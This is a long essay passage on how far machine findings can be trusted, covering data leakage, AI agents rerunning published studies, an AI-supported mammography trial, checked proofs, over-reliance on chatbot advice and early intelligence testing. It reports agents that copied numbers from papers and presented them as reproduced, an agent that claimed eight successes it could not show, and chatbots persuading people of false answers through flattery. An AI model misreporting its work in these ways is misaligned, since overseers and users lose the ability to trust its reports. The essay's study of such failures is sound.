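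Suppose a firm's face-scoring program is no better than a coin toss at picking out conscientious employees, but it has memorised the photographs it learned from. If 30% of the held-out photographs show people who were also in the training set, the program gets those right and half of the rest. Its accuracy on the held-out photographs is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%, but on new applicants it would be 50%.

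Leakage can also happen without any duplicates. Suppose the firm has manager ratings for 50 employees and 1,000 facial measurements that are unrelated to the ratings. By luck, the best measurement will have a correlation of about 0.45 with the ratings. If the firm picks the best few measurements using all 50 people and only then sets ten people aside for testing, those ten have already helped to choose the measurements. The test will look successful even though none of the measurements is useful. To avoid this, the firm should have set the ten people aside before choosing the measurements.

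Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews in which researchers had found errors of this kind in their own fields. The reviews covered 17 fields and 294 affected papers. The two researchers group the errors into three kinds:

- The training and test data are not properly separated, as in both examples above.
- The model uses information it should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for high blood pressure.
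- The test data differ from the cases the claim is about. A study that claims to work on new patients, for example, may test its model on other tissue samples from the same patients.

Kapoor and Narayanan's running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The total cannot give a general error rate because the reviews differ widely. One in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and one in neuroimaging in 18 of 122. They consider their count a minimum, since most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. More recently, van de Mortel and van Wingen found that 45% of the MRI studies in one meta-analysis had used procedures consistent with leakage, according to *scicode-lint* (2026), a paper on a tool for catching such mistakes.

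Kapoor and Narayanan also reviewed 12 papers on predicting civil wars. Four had leakage, including every paper that claimed complex machine learning far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression.

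They point out that nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. This makes leakage harder to spot than the flaws in the criminality studies, where an attentive reader could see that the photographs came from different places. They propose that researchers complete a 21-question form, explaining why each kind of leakage could not have occurred. The form would give reviewers specific claims to check, though it would not stop a dishonest researcher.

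### Rerunning published research

Published studies are another source of known answers, because someone can rerun the analysis and check whether the numbers match. The work is slow, and one effort to reproduce 110 social science papers took 347 researchers, according to *PaperRepro* (2026), so there is good reason to want AI agents to do it.

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested two agents on 54 papers. The researchers had run the code for each result by hand three times and kept only results that came out the same every time. Given the data and code but not the paper, Anthropic's Claude Code got 93.4% of 221 tasks right, and OpenAI's Codex got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right in 78.0% of papers, and Codex did so in 35.8%. Much of the difference came from practical problems such as missing software, which Claude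 Code always fixed.

Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right answer was to say so. The table shows how often each agent did this over three runs.

| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data only | 100% | 100% |
| Also the published paper | 63% | 90% |
| The paper, and an instruction to choose results close to it | 70% | 60% |

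When the agents had the paper, they sometimes copied the missing numbers from it and presented them as reproduced. This is a form of leakage, because the agents could see the answers during the test. For Claude Code, access to the paper caused the problem and the added instruction made no clear difference, though ten tasks are too few to be sure. Having the paper slightly improved both agents' accuracy over all 221 tasks, so someone who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that giving agents the paper was a good idea.

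Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, made the task harder by withholding the code. Agents received the data and methods descriptions from 48 papers, with the results removed, and had to write the analysis themselves. In the three best combinations of model and software, the estimates had the same sign as the published ones about 85% to 91% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of the errors came from papers that did not fully describe what the researchers had done.

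Agents do worse in fields where they have to build more for themselves. In *PAPERBENCHX*, Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best agent fully reproduced 13, and 71 were not fully reproduced by any agent. The agents could often build a plausible model and run a simulation, but they were weakest at checking the results.

An agent's own statement that it has finished a task is poor evidence that it has. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, gave an agent eight small computing tasks, and it claimed success on all eight. Chen found none of the records that the runs should have left. The experiment was a single run by one researcher with an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent was free not to log its work, so it may have completed some tasks without leaving evidence. Chen then required a finished run with its output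 files before accepting a claim, and added a check that rejected vague plans before the work began. With both rules, seven tasks passed and the system blocked the eighth.

Such rules can show that a run took place, but the result may still be wrong. Rerunning the code has a similar limit, because, as *Beyond the Text* (2026) points out, a successful reproduction does not show that the code does what the paper's methods section describes. A study with leakage also produces the same inflated accuracy on every rerun, so its result is reliable but not valid.

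Most developers of research agents do not publish enough for anyone to check individual results. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems and found that the developers of 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run.

### A trial with 106,000 women

AI support for breast screening is much more credible, because researchers tested it on the people it is meant for and waited to see what it had missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results of the Swedish trial in *The Lancet* in January 2026 (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

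Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. In the first, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, which is the standard procedure. Because assignment was random, the groups should have differed little except in how their mammograms were read, a protection against confounds that the criminality studies lacked.

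Radiologists can check a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy, but cancers that everyone missed are harder to count. The trial therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. The table gives the figures per 1,000 women. The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, and the interval cancer rates come from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026).

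| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Total | 7.95 | 6.76 |

Dividing the first row by the last gives the sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that it was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer got the all-clear. The other 1.5%, about 15 women in every 1,000, were called back. So with AI, about 30% of the women called back had cancer (roughly 6.4 out of every 21), compared with 25% without it. Most women who are called back are healthy, and follow-up tests show which ones.

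Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this could easily be chance. The rates correspond to about 82 cases with AI and 93 without, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI-supported reading was not worse than the standard procedure, and the result supports that, but it does not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, yet interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Since the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, most of the extra ones would not have been found within two years without AI. Some would have appeared later, and finding those early probably helps the patient. Others might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks early detection is the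 more likely explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

The trial's protocol set out three analyses in advance, so the researchers could not pick a flattering one afterwards. An earlier report on the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review. The researchers presented this result only as evidence that detection had not fallen.

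The trial's good results apply to a particular combination of software, radiologists and patients. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial does not show what the software would do alone. It also used version 1.7 of a program called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. That is an improvement, but a hospital with the newer version is using a program that the trial did not test.

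### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics allows a stricter test. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks a formal proof one step at a time and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Ding and colleagues call such a checker "sound" and "deterministic", meaning it accepts only valid proofs and always gives the same result for the same proof.

In 2026 AI models used the proof checker Lean on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version was ready a day after the model found the argument. The same month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long certain logic problems take to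 solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) describes how that proof also passed Lean and how people posted simpler proofs within days.

Nobody has to trust the model that found such a proof, or know how it did so. A valid proof is still valid if the agent failed 999 times before finding it, whereas an agent that tries 1,000 statistical analyses and reports the best one has probably found noise. Readers have to trust the checker instead, but it is a much smaller program that does the same job for every proof, so experts can examine it closely.

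People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and Lean would accept a proof that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b. The proof would be correct, but someone who had ordinary subtraction in mind would have proved the wrong thing. A reader should check the final statement and every definition it relies on, and confirm that the proof has no added assumptions or unfinished steps. This is usually far less work than checking the whole argument, but it requires someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

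No similar checker exists for a claim about conscientiousness. A program can confirm that a firm calculated a correlation correctly, but logic alone cannot establish that the firm's measurement captures conscientiousness.

### Does a good record justify trust in an opaque machine?

The screening software has a good record, but nobody can follow how it produces a score. Philosophers disagree about whether the record is enough reason to trust the scores.

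Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for Trust* that a researcher is justified in believing the result of a computer simulation if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even though simulations perform far too many calculations for anyone to follow. They call this view computational reliabilism. People believe their own eyesight on much the same basis, without knowing how it works. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a process is reliable. Researchers can check the program and compare its output with the world, see whether the results hold up when they vary the assumptions, look at the program's past successes and failures, and draw on expert judgement.

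It is hard to decide which cases "most of the time" refers to. A polygraph that works tolerably well on robbery suspects is nearly useless for finding spies, and Transpara's record in Sweden may not carry over to another country or a later version. This does not refute computational reliabilism, but it means that a test record supports only claims about cases like those tested.

Inkeri Koskinen (2024) makes a deeper objection in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*. Scientists constantly depend on work they cannot check, as when a biologist has to accept a statistician's calculations. On a widely held view in philosophy, this dependence requires trust and not just reliance. We only rely on a shelf, because we cannot hold it responsible for collapsing, but we can trust a colleague, whom we can hold responsible for inventing data. On this view, an AI model is not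 a proper object of trust because it cannot be held accountable. If scientists depend on models that nobody understands, the usual account of why scientific collaboration deserves belief does not cover what they are doing. Koskinen argues that philosophers have no good replacement for that account, not that the results are false.

One reply is that scientists have always relied on instruments by trusting the people who built and calibrated them, not by trusting the instruments as they trust colleagues. Koskinen's objection still applies, because the makers of a neural network cannot explain its individual results either, but they don't have to. In the Swedish trial, named researchers could vouch for how they assigned the women, counted the cancers and reported the results, even though nobody could vouch for the software's reasons. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported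 mammography screening* (2026) reports that their funding came from a cancer charity and public bodies. Other people could have held the researchers to account if they had made up the figures.

So Durán and Formanek seem right that a record can justify belief in an opaque machine's results if accountable people produced it. Koskinen's worry becomes much more serious when no accountable person did, and an AI agent can now design a test, run it and write the report. Chen's agent did something like this on a small scale when it reported eight successes of its own, which could not be counted until a person looked for the files.

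## How should an AI adviser report a finding? What readers do with it

Few people who receive a machine finding do as Chen did and look for the files behind it. Most read a sentence in a report or a chat window and decide whether to act on it. That sentence can mislead them even when the analysis was sound.

Readers can over-rely on a machine, following its output when it is wrong, or under-rely on it, ignoring its output when it is right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that under-reliance can do as much harm, although researchers have studied it less. Anything that simply makes people follow a machine less often will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. A good report has to help readers tell right output from wrong, which is much harder.

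### The persuasive brain image

The best-known experiments on machine findings and credulity give reason for caution about this kind of research. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2007) gave 156 American students three short news articles about invented brain-scan studies. Each contained a mistake in reasoning. One concluded that watching television makes people better at mathematics because both activate the temporal lobe. Every student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with text alone, and rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning made sense. They rated the articles with a brain image highest, and those with a bar graph no higher than those with text alone.

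In a second experiment, 128 students rated articles with a brain image higher than articles with an equally colourful map of brain activity that looked less like a brain. In the third, McCabe and Castel used a real BBC article headed "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals". Students who saw it with a brain image agreed more strongly that brain scans could be used as a lie detector.

The evidence was weaker than it sounds. The difference in the second experiment has a p-value of about 0.07, or half that counting only differences in the expected direction. In the third, the image changed the answers to only one of two questions. McCabe and Castel called the effect "not large". Other scholars were less careful. Some wrote in an education journal that brain images make educators and scientists more likely to believe a statement, though all the participants were students.

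Michael, Newman and colleagues wanted to build on the result but could not reproduce it (*On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, 2013). They ran ten experiments with 1,971 people, using the BBC article and the question about lie detection. The brain image raised agreement in six experiments and lowered it in four, and only one difference, in a group of 68 people, was significant. When they combined their data with the original data, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale, compared with 0.26 in the original data alone.

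A small experiment can exaggerate an effect even when the researchers do nothing wrong. McCabe and Castel's third experiment had about 54 students with the image and 54 without. Ratings on this scale typically differ from person to person by about 0.65 points, so chance alone would typically produce a gap between the groups of 0.65 × √(2 ÷ 54), or 0.125 points. A gap has to be about twice that, or 0.25, to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.07, a result from an experiment this size can be significant only if it overstates the effect more than threefold. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need about 1,350 people in each group.

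Michael and colleagues also considered whether readers had become more skeptical of neuroscience since the original study. To check, they repeated another well-known experiment, in which people had found bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying when the explanations contained neuroscience language. That effect held up, at 0.40 points on a seven-point scale across the original and five new experiments. So scientific wording can persuade people where a picture does not. The BBC article already contained a lot of neuroscience, so the picture may have had little to add.

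### What readers already believe

Readers do not credit every scientific-looking claim equally. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, Scurich and Shniderman (2014) had people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. People judged the same study sound if its result agreed with their beliefs and rated it poorly if the result contradicted them.

Many readers of a claim to read character from the face will already half believe it. Jaeger, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy*, asked people how far they agreed with three statements, including that seeing someone's face is enough to learn something about their personality. In a representative sample of 2,624 Dutch people, 52% agreed at least slightly overall, compared with 48% in a British sample, 44% in a Nigerian one and 55% among Dutch students.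 Education and income made no detectable difference in the large Dutch sample.

People who trust their intuitions were more likely to hold this belief, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.41. Scores on a test of whether people question a tempting wrong answer were almost unrelated to the belief, though only the British sample took that test. The students also judged the trustworthiness of 20 strangers from photographs, and those who trusted their intuitions were more confident in their judgements. Jaeger and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who held the belief more strongly were more willing to let employers and police use face-profiling software. When a firm tells its managers that the software has found low conscientiousness, the claim may already seem plausible to many of them.

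### Following wrong advice

In 2015 researchers described "algorithm aversion", in which people trust a computer's advice less than its record deserves, and in 2019 others described "algorithm appreciation", in which people trust it too much. Which one occurs depends on the task and the person. The 2019 work also found that professional forecasters gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. In most of those experiments, the advice was a number or a single choice, but people now get advice from chatbots that can answer in fluent prose and argue back.

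In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their chatbot almost always got wrong. All participants could decline to answer, and some could consult the chatbot. The table shows how often people declined.

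| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Live chatbot, if the person asked for it | 36% | 6% |
| Wrong answers prepared in advance, if the person asked | 44% | 3% |
| The same, with a reward for right answers, a penalty for wrong ones and a reminder before each question | 41% | 8% |
| AI answer shown automatically, no reward | 35% | 1% |
| AI answer shown automatically, with reward and penalty | 39% | 7% |

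In another of the experiments, average confidence rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. When people with AI faced rewards and penalties of ten cents a question, they asked the chatbot less often and got 17% of answers right instead of 10%. That was about half the rate of people who had the same incentive and no AI.

The experiments do not show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that it would get wrong. Three stronger models that they checked often got the same questions right. It is also reasonable to believe a source that has usually been right about films. But the AI's wrong answers led many people who would have admitted that they did not know to give a wrong answer with confidence.

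*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, then measured how often it persuaded the participant in the fifth.

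When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. When nobody told them the answers, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Jones and colleagues did not treat that reversal as a real difference, but people had clearly failed to notice which chatbot was right. The questions were hard. Students who answered them without help in a preliminary test were right 47% of the time, slightly below chance, so people had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against.

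When people received feedback, an adviser that had been right four times persuaded them of a false answer about as easily as a true one, although only 24 people were in that position. Chatbots persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for other participants. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

People who use trait findings rarely get feedback. If a firm rejects an applicant because software gave them a low score for conscientiousness, it never finds out how well that person would have worked. It can check the scores only against the performance of the people it hired, whom it chose partly by those scores.

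A richer display can make people trust an AI's advice more without making them better at judging it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI whose advice was right 75% of the time. With the plainest display, people followed right advice 67.8% of the time and rejected wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With the richest display, they followed right advice more often (77.4%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4%).

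Whether that is an improvement depends on the adviser. Suppose that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision, and let q be the share of advice that is right. The richer display then changes the share of right decisions by

9.6 × q − 8.4 × (1 − q) percentage points

For an adviser that is right 75% of the time, this is a gain of about five points. The gain disappears when the adviser's accuracy falls to about 47%. Only about 4% of the flags from the hypothetical detector in the polygraph section were correct. For flags like those, the richer display would cause a loss of almost eight points if people responded to it in the same way.

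### Labels and lost hedges

If people trust machines too readily, labelling machine-written text seems sensible, and labels do tend to lower trust. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people rated the same text higher when it was labelled "Human" than when it was labelled "AI". In 13 experiments by another team, people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI were trusted less.

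An experiment by Akpinar and colleagues suggests that readers' beliefs about who wrote a text affect how they rate it. The researchers showed 69 people with a background in machine learning three versions of research abstracts: the original, one written by a small 2024 model, and the original as edited by that model. The readers could not reliably tell the versions apart, though they were confident that they could. They gave better ratings to abstracts they thought a person had written. Of the three versions, the edited one got the best ratings.

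*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which researchers prepared abstracts for a mock conference, starting from text written by a person or an AI. Researchers who did not know the source changed the AI text less than the human text, often because they found it more readable. Reviewers accepted the finished abstracts at similar rates regardless of source.

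Passing a text between AIs can make it more credible, which seems to point the opposite way from the work on labels. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran a version of the telephone game. They gave a model a text and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI agent, which received only that message and the same instruction. Each chain had 100 steps, and they ran each one 100 times.

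The starting text was a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate three libraries, with 26 tracked details. About nine survived, and most of the losses came within the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived. Hedges, such as a councilman's view that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step, so three steps would leave about one in eight. A chain far shorter than 100 steps could therefore strip the qualifications from a finding.

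A second test used ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, with the same facts but different degrees of certainty. One called the link speculative, and another called it a mathematical fact. After 100 steps, the cautious versions had become more assertive and the most assertive ones milder, so all ten had about the same moderate tone. People then read either the originals or the relayed versions and rated them on a seven-point scale.

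| Credibility rating | Original | After 100 relays |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious text | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Assertive text | 3.42 | 4.31 |

Lost hedges cannot explain both rows, because the assertive text lost exaggerations instead. A likelier explanation is that people prefer moderate confidence, and both originals were written in an extreme style that few scientists would use. That makes it harder to predict what would happen to an ordinary report with two or three sensible qualifications. Still, the cautious text became more credible without any new evidence, and readers thought its level of confidence more appropriate than before.

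The credibility did not make them more willing to use sweeteners. In the test with the news article, people who read the relayed version answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for those who read the original. They noticed that the relayed version gave them less information.

The evidence on labels and the evidence on relays are consistent, because a finding's source and its wording affect trust separately. A label lowers trust in good and bad findings alike, and smooth wording raises trust in both, so neither helps a reader judge whether the applicant is conscientious.

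Adding another AI as a checker may not solve the problem either. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), people and AI models graded 70 research proposals by student teams. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave higher scores to proposals that students had developed with AI, but the human reviewers did not.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

An AI adviser can say how unsure it is. *Is That Clear?* (2026), which reviews earlier trials, reports that people relied less on a chatbot's answers when it expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but". It is hard to make that doubt match the evidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that the chatbots of the time seldom expressed uncertainty, even when they were wrong. When the researchers asked the chatbots to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident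 answers were wrong. People relied heavily on the answers with or without expressions of certainty.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the people whose ratings developers use to train chatbots preferred text without expressions of uncertainty. A company that trains a model to please such raters may be teaching it not to hedge.

Explanations tend to make people accept right and wrong answers alike, according to *Is That Clear?* and *PaperTrail* (2026). People may take an explanation as a sign of competence without checking it. Sources that readers can look up work better because they help people reject wrong answers. But both explanations and sources made people less willing to ask the chatbot follow-up questions.

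Another approach is to make people think first. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists two ways to do this, asking people for their own decision before they see the AI's and delaying the AI's recommendation. Such measures can reduce over-reliance, but people like them less. A firm could require a manager to write down a view of an applicant, based on the interview and references, before opening the score. The manager would then at least notice any disagreement with the score, but might resent the extra step.

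*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to a chatbot's advice on logic problems and on estimates, such as a count of chickpeas, in a trial with 400 participants. The first added a standing disclaimer like the one under ChatGPT's answers. The second highlighted the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The third removed the direct answer and left only reasoning from which people had to work it out. All three could reduce over-reliance in some settings, but they generally did not help people rely on the advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. The second and third also often took people longer.

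The feedback that Jones and colleagues provided produced the clearest improvement in any of these experiments. An adviser that reports on a trait usually cannot supply the true answer, but it can report how often the same method was right when someone checked.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to be "calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning". If Claude is calibrated, about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence will turn out to be true. The document also says that Claude should help people to be "smarter and saner", and treats their ability to reason for themselves as worth protecting.

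OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, tells its assistant to communicate uncertainty "whenever it would (or should) influence the user's behavior". It also tells the assistant not to steer users towards an agenda of its own. It ranks five outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The ranking places a hedged right answer below a confident one, but it doesn't show how sure the assistant should be before it drops the hedge. That depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Suppose the outcomes, from best to worst, are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. A confident answer is then better than a hedged one whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If a confident wrong answer loses six points instead of two, the assistant should drop the hedge only when that chance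 is above about 83%. For a finding that could lose someone their job, the second scale seems much more realistic.

The experiments on film questions also suggest that respecting people's judgement takes more than leaving the final decision to them. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants were free to ignore the chatbot and say they did not know, but hardly any did.

### One finding, rewritten

Suppose the firm that films its job applicants asks an AI adviser to summarise the software's output, and the adviser writes: "The analysis shows low conscientiousness." Suppose also that the firm has tested the software on 400 employees whose videos had played no part in building it. The correlation between the software's score and the employees' own answers to a conscientiousness questionnaire was 0.25. This applicant scored one standard deviation below the average, which is lower than about 84% of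 applicants. The adviser could have written this instead:

> The video is weak evidence about this applicant's conscientiousness. The software measured the face in one video, not how the person works, and the score was lower than about 84% of applicants' scores. In a test on 400 employees, scores accounted for about 6% of the differences in answers to a conscientiousness questionnaire. Of 100 applicants with this score, about 60 would be in the lower half on that questionnaire and about 40 in the upper half, compared with an expected 50 and 50 without the video. A second video with different lighting and camera height could produce a score near the average, which would return the estimate to 50 and 50. References or a sample of the person's work would be better evidence.

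The original sentence was probably false. If "low" means the bottom fifth of applicants, a person with this score has about a 27% chance of being low, compared with 20% for an applicant picked at random. Because the score's correlation with the trait is 0.25, this applicant's expected level of the trait is a quarter of a standard deviation below average, and people with the same score vary almost as much as people in general.

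The word "shows" was also misleading because it merged two kinds of confidence. The adviser can be almost certain that the software produced this score, but it should be much less certain about what the score means. A chatbot that says it is "highly confident in this result" may be correct about the calculation, while the manager takes the statement as confidence about the applicant.

The figure of 60 in 100 is uncertain. With 400 employees in the test, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.16 and 0.34, which would put the figure between 56 and 64. The adviser could add this range, but it would not affect what a manager should do. A confound in the test, such as better lighting for the best-rated staff, would matter more, and the adviser should mention any it knows of.

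The rewritten version puts the weakness of the evidence in the claim itself. Experiments with relayed texts suggest that when another AI summarises an assertive sentence followed by a caveat, it may drop the caveat. "Weak evidence" and "60 in 100" are harder to drop because little of the message is left without them. But nobody has tested this particular wording, and percentages also tended to disappear early in those experiments.

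### Will anyone read it?

The original sentence has five words and the new one has well over a hundred. A manager with 80 applicants would have to read some ten thousand words of careful qualifications and would soon stop. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using an AI because they found it too burdensome to weigh its output.

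Hedging everything can also do harm. Suppose that a disclaimer makes people ten percentage points less likely to follow an adviser's yes-or-no advice, whether or not the advice is right. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, people lose nine points of accuracy by ignoring good advice and gain one by ignoring bad advice, a net loss of eight. If it is right half the time, the gains and losses cancel out. A standing disclaimer therefore helps only when the adviser is wrong more often than right.

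This is a strong objection to uniform caution, but a much weaker one to a report that states the odds for the particular finding, because those odds differ between good and poor findings. In the applicant's case, the evidence supports making the finding easier to ignore.

The adviser could also keep quiet when a finding is this weak. Wolczynski and colleagues tested how people respond to an adviser that sometimes declines to advise. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions, and the AI either advised on every one or held back on some, chosen at random by the researchers. The advice was always sound, and participants never learned whether their decisions were right.

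People who thought they knew a lot about finance followed the selective adviser more often than the constant one. With the constant adviser, they became less willing to follow advice over time, apparently because they tired of weighing it against their own opinion. People who thought they knew little tended to follow the selective adviser less. So silence about weak findings may keep expert readers attentive, but it could put off the novices who most want help. A manager who had paid for a face-scoring program would also wonder why it reported nothing. Some chatbots already refuse certain requests, such as guessing a person's sexual orientation from a photograph.

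A sensible compromise is to put the conclusion and its strength in the first line, followed by the details for anyone who wants to check. The first line has to be safe for someone who reads nothing else, and odds alone may not be enough for that. In the Swedish screening trial, about 30% of the women whom doctors called back after AI-supported reading had cancer. Telling one of these women "You probably do not have cancer" would be accurate, but dangerous if it led her to skip the follow-up test. Her first line should tell her to have the test and then give the odds. The applicant's manager needs only "weak evidence, about 60 to 40 where a guess would be 50 to 50", and can go back to the references.

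## What may the finding be used for? Intelligence tests, courts and regulators

Even if an adviser reports weak evidence carefully, the manager who reads the report can still reject the applicant. Law and policy determine whether he is allowed to. In the early twentieth century, American officials had few rules about how they could use intelligence scores, and within 20 years they were using them to help decide who could enter the country and who could have children.

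### Goddard at Ellis Island

The French psychologist Alfred Binet published the first practical intelligence test in 1905 to identify schoolchildren who needed extra help. Its results were soon expressed as a mental age, the age at which an average child does equally well. Henry Goddard, who directed research at a New Jersey institution for people then called feeble-minded, brought the test to America. He classed adults with a mental age of 12 or less as feeble-minded, a limit he had based on the institution's residents, not on ordinary adults.

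American law already barred feeble-minded immigrants, so someone with a low score could be sent back across the Atlantic. On an early visit to Ellis Island, the immigration station in New York harbour, Goddard picked out a young man who looked defective to him and tested him through an interpreter. The young man scored a mental age of eight. The interpreter protested that he himself could not have answered the questions when he first arrived in America, but this did not persuade Goddard.

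In 1913 Goddard's assistants tested 152 Jewish, Hungarian, Italian and Russian immigrants, leaving out people who seemed obviously normal or obviously feeble-minded. Between 79% and 87% of each group scored as feeble-minded on the test. Goddard found this hard to believe, so he dropped some of the questions that most people had failed, which lowered the figures to between 40% and 50%. The immigrants had just got off a ship and spoke no English, and many had never held a pencil, but Goddard did not conclude that the test was unsuitable for them.

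Goddard reported that deportations for mental deficiency in 1914 were 570% above the average for the five years before 1913, and credited doctors who had come to believe in mental tests. His defenders point out that he described his groups as highly selected. He also thought that poor surroundings probably explained the low scores and that the immigrants' children would be of average intelligence, but these sensible qualifications did not help people who had already been deported.

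### The Army tests

When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the psychologist Robert Yerkes persuaded the Army to test its recruits. His team examined about 1.75 million men. Those who could read English took a written test called Alpha, and the others took Beta, which used pictures and symbols. Each man received a grade from A to E.

Some Alpha questions tested familiarity with American life. One asked whether Crisco, a cooking fat, was a patent medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food product. Beta avoided English, but one part asked men to draw what was missing from pictures such as a tennis court without a net.

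In *The Mismeasure of Man*, Gould wrote that examiners explained Beta mostly by gesture, in crowded rooms, to men who then had to write their answers against the clock. On several parts of the tests the most common score was zero, which suggests that many men had not understood what to do. Men who failed Alpha were supposed to take Beta, and those who failed Beta to be examined individually, but the camps were often too busy to do this.

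Russell Warne and colleagues argued in 2019 that Gould had judged Beta unfairly, and that it was a reasonable test by the standards of its day and could measure intelligence. They may be right about men who understood the instructions, but the test could still be a poor measure of a farm labourer who had arrived from Sicily the year before.

The average mental age of the white recruits was about 13. Goddard had coined the term "moron" for the mildest grade of feeble-mindedness. Yerkes's own report noted that if the term meant anyone with a mental age below 13, 47.3% of white recruits would have been morons. Applied to nearly half of the population, the label could not mean what it had meant in Goddard's institution.

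### Brigham's book

In 1923 Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who had worked on the Army tests, published *A Study of American Intelligence*. He divided Europeans into Nordic, Alpine and Mediterranean races, estimated how much of each "blood" every country had, and concluded from the Army scores that Nordics were the most intelligent. He warned that immigration was lowering the nation's intelligence.

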